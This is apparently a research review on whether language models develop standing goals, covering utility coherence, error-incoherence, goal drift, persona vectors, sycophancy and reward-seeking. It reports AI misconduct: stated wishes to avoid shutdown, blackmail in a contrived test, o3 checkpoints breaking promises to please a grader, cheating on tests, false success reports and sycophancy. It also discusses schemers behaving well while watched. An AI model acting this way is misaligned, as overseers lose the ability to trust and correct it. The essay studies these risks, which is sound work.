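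The base version of Llama 70B showed no such advantage. It was reading answers written by its post-trained version, so this comparison alone doesn't show how a base model reads its own text. The researchers therefore tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at four stages of training, each time on text it had written at that stage. The base model read its own text much as it read other models' text. A difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only where the formatting marked the text as the Assistant's. Training on preferred responses extended the difference to text without that marking, and reinforcement learning increased it.

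Supervised fine-tuning trains on responses the model didn't write, so a model can learn to treat its own text differently without learning from the consequences of its outputs. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the Assistant's turns, or on responses selected for quality, may matter more than training on the model's own outputs. They also propose a mechanism in which a model becomes more confident about the next token when the tokens it reads are less surprising than it expected. This happens in base models too. Post-training makes the model more confident when it writes as the Assistant, so its own answers contain fewer surprises, which could make it even more confident.

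On this explanation, the effect, which the researchers call implicit recognition, doesn't require the model to think "I wrote this". When asked, post-trained Llama 70B could also report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. It did this through a different mechanism, which compared the answer with the topic the model had settled on. Post-trained models also settled on a topic before their first word much more often than base models did. For example, when asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a base model chose many different foods across its answers, while the post-trained model repeatedly chose the same few.

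The base model's behaviour also provides some evidence about the incentive to influence text. janus noted that a predictor that valued accuracy should write predictable text when it can. When base Llama 70B continued web text by ordinary sampling, the entropy of its predictions stayed roughly level as it wrote. It fell only when the researchers made the sampling favour likely tokens, a change outside the network that removes surprises. The test covered one model and 20 continuations per setting, but the result is what we would expect from a predictor that doesn't try to control its inputs.

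Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the change in post-training as a shift from simulating characters toward *enaction*, in which a model treats the character's words as its own actions. They consider a model's ability to recognize its own outputs to be one part of situational awareness, and only speculate that it could help a model recognize when it is being tested or trained. They don't know how models recognize their own text, and style may be enough. Some of the experiments used only Llama 70B, all the models were well behind the frontier, and none of the tasks mixed a model's own writing with tool outputs and files, as agent tasks do.

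## Whether behaviour becomes more coherent with scale

If falling loss gave models standing goals, better predictors should increasingly act as if they had one stable set of preferences. Some researchers test this by checking whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. Others check whether its mistakes follow a pattern, or whether it sticks to an assigned goal during a long task. Almost all of these studies use post-trained models and compare them by size or benchmark score, so they provide little direct evidence about the effect of lower next-token loss.

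### Asking models what they want

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large sets of test questions, known as model-written evaluations. Some of the questions were about whether a model would want to avoid being shut down. The team compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of preference training, including base models with none. Larger models more often gave answers that expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. More preference training made models more likely to express a desire to avoid shutdown.

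A model's answer that it would resist shutdown shows only what it writes when asked. A base model that has read many stories about computers resisting shutdown may predict that reply from the AI in a dialogue, and a better predictor may do so more reliably. The answer would be evidence of a standing goal only if the preference also affected what the model does in other contexts.

Even the answers can be unstable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a post-trained model, the same question 30 times, using one of these questions about being disconnected. It switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. However, they picked this question because it was among the most variable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a further gap between preferences and behaviour. In one earlier study, models' measured preferences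 matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### Fitting choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern across many choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 chat models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". All the models had been through post-training, and the researchers ranked them by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

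They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. If a model chooses a car over a kayak 79% of the time, their utilities are 0.8 apart. If it chooses the kayak over a parrot 69% of the time, those are 0.5 apart. The model should then choose the car over the parrot 90% of the time, because Φ(1.3) is 0.90. If real choices often break such predictions, no utility function fits them well.

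A utility function fit the models' preferences steadily better as their MMLU scores rose. More capable models were also more decisive, and they rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. These models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Probes could predict the utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models.

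This is the best evidence that stated preferences become more coherent with capability. But models with higher MMLU scores may also have had better post-training, and the study included no base models that could help separate the effect of capability from that of post-training.

The simulator view can explain much of the result, since a better simulator should play a character more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One network can therefore express quite different rankings depending on the prompt. A good fit shows that the Assistant character answers such questions consistently, but doesn't show that the network favours the same outcomes whichever character it predicts.

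### Wording, order and the option not to choose

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request and placed it after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options mattered more. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the researchers raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. The researchers infer that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Treating such answers as a 50–50 preference made the utility functions better at predicting other choices, which supports this inference.

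Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are more doubtful that such tests reveal stable preferences. They gave five post-trained models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied the format, but did not compare models by size or loss. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when models are allowed to answer that they are indifferent. Forcing a choice can turn a very slight preference into a firm place in the ranking, so an orderly ranking doesn't show that the model cares much about most of the outcomes in it.

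*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that when a model must answer with one token, its token probabilities have exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, so one can always read a utility for each option directly from the network's output. Coherent choice also requires these utilities to stay the same when the options change. Suppose a model chooses a safe investment twice as often as a risky one. Adding a third investment that is plainly worse than one of them should leave the two-to-one ratio unchanged, but in the paper's experiments, adding such options routinely changed the odds. Estimated attitudes to risk differed by nearly a factor of four between model families, but the paper doesn't relate these differences to loss.

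### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues study coherence by looking at how models fail. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" fails differently across attempts. The phrase comes from a 2023 survey by a member of the team, which covered 60 entities, made up of AI models, humans, other organisms and institutions. Some people ranked them by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent.

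The paper measures this by having a model attempt the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

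Suppose a model writes programs that score 1 if they pass a test and 0 if they fail, and they pass 60% of the time. The average score is 0.4 below the target, so bias² is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total error is therefore 0.40, and error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, is 60%. A better model passes 90% of the time, which gives a bias² of 0.01, a variance of 0.09 and a total error of 0.10. It fails less often and its results vary less, but its error-incoherence is 90% because bias² fell by a larger proportion than variance.

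Improvement can also lower the share. If a model learns to pass every time the tests it used to pass only sometimes, but still always fails some others, all of its remaining error is bias. A change in error-incoherence therefore shows which kind of error is disappearing faster, but not whether the model has become more erratic overall.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all post-trained to reason before answering. The tasks included science questions, software problems and model-written evaluations about safety. Across all these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

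Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To test this, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. One critic suggested that a long argument may make more of a question's possible answers seem plausible than a short one can, in which case the pattern would reflect the questions rather than how models reason.

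A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more reliably, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged. However, averaging can't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

To study the effect of size, the team used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not show one on MMLU. The team did not measure next-token loss in any of these comparisons.

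### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

Another experiment in the paper bears more directly on prediction, because it used small transformers trained from scratch on next-token prediction alone and measured their loss. The training text recorded an optimizer at work on the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

This describes a bowl in four dimensions whose lowest point is b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times as curved in one direction as in another. The optimizer moves downhill in small steps of fixed length. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of its runs, each 4,096 steps long, and wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict these strings. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 new starting points, with every step starting where the model's previous one ended.

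Next-token loss fell with model size along a power law. In the runs, bias was the distance between the average end point and the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the scatter of end points around their average. Both fell with size, but bias fell much faster, so error-incoherence rose. Larger models also followed the true path for longer. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

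The experiment shows that predicting the record of a goal-directed process can teach a network to carry out that process. But every document in the training data came from the same optimizer with the same objective, so the network had no other goal to learn. Human text contains many conflicting aims, and the experiment doesn't show which of them, if any, would become a standing goal.

The variance also has a different meaning here. The models always chose the most probable permitted token, so repeating a run from the same starting point would give the same result. The variance comes from differences between starting points, whereas in the language-model experiments it comes partly from random sampling.

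### Objections to the interpretation

One objection in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking, although the paper measures only the share of error due to variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent despite almost never failing, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

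The post also says that the paper is selective in which results it emphasizes, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups. In the optimizer experiment, small models have a large bias because they get stuck before reaching the minimum, so the bias reflects a lack of ability rather than pursuit of a different objective.

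Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that systems which optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. The post replies that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Critics of the counting arguments about scheming made much the same objection.

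Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. The new wording distinguishes the measure from overall error and from how consistent a model's successes are. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the link between error-incoherence and longer tasks their most robust finding. This is a fair reading of the data, and much weaker than the claim that smarter models are generally less coherent.

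The two sides still disagree about deceptive models. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that its developers didn't want. The critic answered that such a model would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so its errors on their tests could be ordinary mistakes that reveal nothing about the goal it would pursue later.

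A commenter defended the paper's approach on other grounds, arguing that a model with strong general abilities and the wrong objective would know the best action for that objective and should take it every time. Scattered failures would then be some evidence against such a model. This is reasonable for goals that would affect behaviour on the tested tasks. But sometimes the best strategy is random, as in poker, where a player who always bluffs with the same hands becomes easy to beat.

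### How a goal can coexist with inconsistent errors

A standing goal need not control every output. Suppose product A suits users better, so a model should always recommend it, but ordinary mistakes lead the model to recommend product B in 10% of conversations. A standing preference for B's maker raises this to 15%. If we score A as 1 and B as 0, the total error is 0.15, of which 0.1275 is variance, so error-incoherence is 85%. Over a million conversations, the preference would still produce 50,000 extra recommendations for B, but checking whether each failure repeats would miss the preference.

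A goal might also appear only in situations that the benchmark leaves out, and would then add nothing to the measured error. Consistent errors also don't show that a model has a goal. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time, even if it has no goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

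### Keeping an assigned goal over a long task

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep the goal their instructions give them. Four post-trained models were each put in charge of a simulated investment fund. The goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund in some runs and to maximize profit in others. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent toward the other goal without directly telling it to switch. The study compared models by general capability and did not measure loss.

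The main drift score measures how far the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. An agent that invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. When the instructions merely stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 rounds of trading. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal greatly reduced drift, and the relative reduction was larger for the more capable models. In this test, greater capability seems to have made models more responsive to their context, as we would expect of prompted agency.

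In a harder test, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed investing in low-emission companies in all 240 runs, which had up to 64 rounds of profit-seeking. The hardest version, which combined the longest profit phase with pressure from emails and news, was the only one in which it often failed to sell its old high-emission shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after just 16 rounds, even without that pressure.

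Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with an equally long string of one repeated token caused much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they cleared the record of earlier trades but let the agent keep its shares, a longer profit phase no longer led to more drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the agent was more likely to continue with nonsense instead of trading if the record was longer. These results suggest that agents drift because they continue the pattern of behaviour in their context, as a text predictor would, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

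The agents did show signs of a preference that was not in their instructions. Messages were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Arike and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training for those traits. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how long current agents can keep a goal.

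## How training data and post-training shape goals

Better prediction alone doesn't explain the preference for being helpful that Arike and colleagues saw in their agents. Two networks trained on different texts can reach the same loss, but each will have learned to continue its own training text. To find out where such tendencies come from, researchers have changed the content of the training text or followed one model through successive stages of training.

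### Directions for traits

A *persona vector* is a direction in a network's activations that separates text showing some trait, such as cruelty, from text showing its opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be evil. The researchers instead described a character called Alex who sets out to harm people, and had the model continue a passage about, for example, Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They repeated this with a harmless Alex. Another model scored each continuation for coherence and for the intended trait, and the researchers kept those that did well on both. The persona vector v is the difference between two averages:

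v = average activations (evil) − average activations (harmless).

This difference might only reflect incidental wording, so they tested it by steering the model. They added a multiple of v to its activations at one layer while it responded to neutral prompts, and measured whether the responses showed more of the trait. The average score for evil rose from 1.3 to about 23 on a 100-point scale with dialogue prompts, and from 1.9 to about 9 with narrative prompts.

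The method began to work 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Before that, the model couldn't write well enough for the test, so the directions may have formed earlier. Steering toward evil had reached roughly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the loss of a model this size would fall by roughly another 0.5 nats between then and 5 trillion tokens. Much of the fall in loss therefore came after the model could represent this trait. Humour developed more slowly and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

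Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished assistant. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) with those from the end of pretraining, so the directions changed considerably but kept their effect. Most of these results held for Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, although its vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining hardly affected the finished assistant. In OLMo 3, evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out mainly after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

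Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out personas that pretraining has already formed. Their evidence supports this for the representations, since a direction from the base model still works in the assistant. But having a direction for evil doesn't mean a model has an evil goal, because such a direction is useful in any network that predicts the lines of both villains and nurses. Without steering, the base model scored close to zero for evil.

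### Changing what the text says about AI

If a base model learns from text how various characters behave, then the way the text portrays AI should affect how the model plays an AI character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining.

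The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they replaced most discussion of AI with other documents. They trained the remaining two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. These systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then asked the base models to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

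| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The held-out scenarios matter because the training documents closely resembled the other scenarios. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs improved results on both sets, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference on the held-out set. The improvement when the researchers removed ordinary writing about AI from the training data is better evidence that such writing does harm.

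All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of responses. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs only during midtraining gave most of the benefit.

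Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points, so the models had similar abilities. The main results don't include next-token loss, so we don't know whether the models predicted text equally well. In principle they could have, because a network lowers its loss by predicting that AI characters will behave like the AIs in its training documents, whether those AIs are trustworthy or treacherous.

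The scenarios described each model as an AI assistant, so the answers show how the model predicts such a character would act. This is prompted agency, but it would matter a great deal in a product where the model always plays this character.

### Writing a character into the training text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build the assistant's character during pretraining. They inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. Another model wrote each comment, judging the preceding passage against a written constitution of values. After an account of a fraud, for example, a comment might explain why it is wrong to deceive people. The same special marker preceded each comment and, later, the assistant's replies in conversation. The comments added about 0.55% to the training text, and the model learned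 them through the usual next-token loss.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for one model and only during midtraining for another. Both were scored on exactly the same tokens, but in a different order. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, with responses written in the style of the comments.

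In moral dilemmas that the training didn't cover, the model with early comments was 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices, such as deception, than the model with late comments, and 18 points better than a model with none. It also ranked truthfulness and justice as its top values, while the models without early comments ranked learning and creativity highest. When the models had only 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantages in the dilemmas were only about 4 and 2 points. The benefit may therefore grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

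This is evidence for what Hubinger called path dependence, since the order of the text changed the values the finished model expressed. The models had broadly similar capabilities, though at the larger size those with comments in midtraining did slightly worse. The main results again leave out next-token loss, so they don't show whether models with equal loss ended up with different values.

Post-training still had to connect the assistant to the character in the comments. The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning responses were in the same style as the comments. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while a model without comments never cited them. Further training on chemistry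 lessons weakened every model's values, though the models with early comments kept their lead.

The character's values stay the same whether the document is about fraud or gardening, which makes them more persistent than the aims of a character in a single story. However, the model learns to express these values after the marker that introduces the character's text, and it still predicts everyone else's text as before. A standing goal would also affect what the model writes for the others. The dilemmas measured only to which of two given answers the model assigned the higher probability, not what it would do in a long task.

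### Tracing sycophancy through training

Sycophancy is the tendency to change an answer to suit the user when the user has offered no new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked it across 741 training checkpoints from 30 open models.

Their main test begins with a short moral account, such as one whose narrator secretly gives peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again. They measure yielding by how much more likely the model is to reverse the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark. This comparison is essential because a partly trained model may reverse the verdict even when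 the user doesn't disagree, as OLMo 3 7B did 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

How much a model yielded depended on its training data. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after the developers began adding instructions to the pretraining text. K2-Horizon, another open model, yielded from its earliest public checkpoint. In Apertus, yielding showed no lasting trend over 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, although the model's loss presumably kept falling. Yielding then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. Most of the models were already sycophantic before post-training, which typically raised or lowered their sycophancy by about 0.11.

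Which questions a model yields on is a different matter. To study this, Huang and Cai predicted how much a finished model would yield on each question from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's own pattern of yielding and calculated

I = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it).

If the pattern reduces the squared prediction error from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. For base models, the median was only 0.03. For checkpoints taken after training on pairs of responses, it was usually between 0.78 and 0.97, so the finished model's pattern had mostly formed by then.

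Models that share a base can have different weak points. In the peanut case, the probability that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when it met disagreement. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama base model, the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

Five versions of OLMo 3 were exceptions. Their developers had applied reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first, and the base model's pattern gave values of I between 0.33 and 0.94. This suggests that training on the model's own answers preserved more of the base model's pattern than training on responses from elsewhere did. Huang and Cai caution that data, methods and length of training changed together, so they can't say which was responsible.

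Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no later stage. It was confused about the date and used blackmail in a highly contrived test. Having a different model write the responses to some small sets of training prompts removed these behaviours, but dropping those prompts from training did not. They conclude that both behaviours came largely from the model that wrote the original responses. Because supervised fine-tuning uses next-token loss, a network can pick up a harmful tendency by predicting text in which that tendency is hard to see.

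### What reinforcement learning rewards instead

In reinforcement learning, a grader gives a reward R(y) to each answer y that the model writes, and training tries to increase the average reward

J = Σ p(y) R(y),

where p(y) is the model's probability of writing that answer.

Suppose that in the training text, programmers who fail to fix a bug admit it 70% of the time and falsely report success 30% of the time. A perfect predictor reproduces those proportions. If a careless grader gives 1 point for a report of success and 0 for an admission, this predictor earns 0.3 on average, and a model that always reports success earns 1. The second model earns more reward even though it would have a higher prediction loss on the training text. Developers often add a separate penalty for straying too far from the original model.

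Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that the grader doesn't score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z measures the trait in an answer and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

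Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones sound confident. Overall, 40% sound confident. If training doubles the weight of correct answers, they become two-thirds of the total, and the confident share rises to about 47%. The equation gives the same increase, 0.1/1.5, or about 7 percentage points. The grader rewarded only correctness, but confident answers became more common because correct answers were more likely to sound confident.

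Soubki and colleagues tested their version on language models trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The estimates from their version closely matched the changes they measured. Apollo Research, which developed its own framework with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, hopes such measurements will help test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

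### Siding with the grader

A model could earn high rewards by learning many separate skills, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second *reward-seeking* and measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this dependence while the grader rewards what the developers want, because both kinds of model then behave the same way.

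The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on synthetic documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

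They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also ran 14 programming evaluations in which the documents described style preferences, such as double quotation marks. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, the models' choices changed much less over the run, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

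In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on programming tests. The documents shifted its behaviour toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results come closer to showing a standing goal than anything in the studies of base models. The late o3 checkpoint sought the grader's approval whether the question concerned honesty or quotation marks, and it switched between opposite actions depending on which it believed would earn that approval. But all of these tasks resembled ones that a grader might score. Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might seek reward in programming tasks but not in casual conversation. Their method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks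 it to protect some other aim.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and did not find the effect.

The variety of training tasks is one possible reason for such differences. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a habit suited to one kind of task competes with reasoning about reward, which is useful in all of them. More varied training favours the reasoning, even if the model rarely reasons that way at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability of reasoning about reward can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly fixed factor. This is a hypothesis about reinforcement learning in general, and the toy model doesn't test whether it explains the difference between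 o3 and OLMo 3.

### Selecting tendencies or creating them

One interpretation of these findings is that post-training selects among tendencies the base model already has. Reinforcement learning gives this some support, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a hundred will show up about 100 times in 10,000 samples, but one that appears in one answer in a million has only about a 1% chance of showing up at all. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning affects what the training amplifies. The early persona vectors also fit this interpretation, as do the OLMo 3 versions that kept much of their base model's pattern of sycophancy.

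Minder and colleagues make the stronger claim that post-training cannot install values the model didn't learn in pretraining. Their experiments show only that one recipe for fine-tuning small models failed to produce certain values unless the training data had included the comments from the start.

*Story Imprinting* gives reasons to doubt the strong claim. Besides its experiments on sabotage and bees, the paper describes fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6, a post-trained model, on 4,000 stories about a helper who always gives good advice. In some versions, the helper's body language suggests a liking for spreadsheet work, and in others a dislike of it, but the helper never mentions either. When the assistant later had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories that implied liking, 16% after stories that implied dislike, and 43%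 after stories without these hints. The preference also spread to tasks that weren't in the stories. The model trained on stories that implied liking chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films more often.

Pretraining may still determine which stories influence a model. When helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Instructions to be dismissive reversed this preference. The pattern was largely the same in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, that was fine-tuned on the stories and then prompted with examples of helpful or dismissive dialogue. The effect was much weaker when the stories were mixed with text similar to pretraining data.

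Later training therefore seems to add new traits to groups of characters the base model already has. The sycophancy results also fit this. Most models learn to yield to users in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning and preference training largely determine when they do.

The starting model doesn't determine the result either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran reinforcement learning 60 times on a 2-billion-parameter chat model that chose the reward for its own answers. The prompts and their order were the same in every run, but half the runs worded the request for a reward differently. The resulting models included one that loved the universe, a Party loyalist, and one that praised its own drafts as worth full marks. This toy project used an unusually loose reward. It shows that chance can determine which tendencies grow when the reward doesn't, but it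 doesn't show whether those personas were already present in the model.

The available comparisons don't show whether training selected reward-seeking that the base model could already produce or created it. Pretraining text includes discussions of graders, exams and cheating, so a base model could already predict a character who works out what an examiner wants. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning and found that the tendency grew between them, but this comparison doesn't show how much of it the base model had. The growth is also poor evidence that lower next-token loss creates goals, because the run rewarded o3 for answers it had written itself rather than for predicting existing text.
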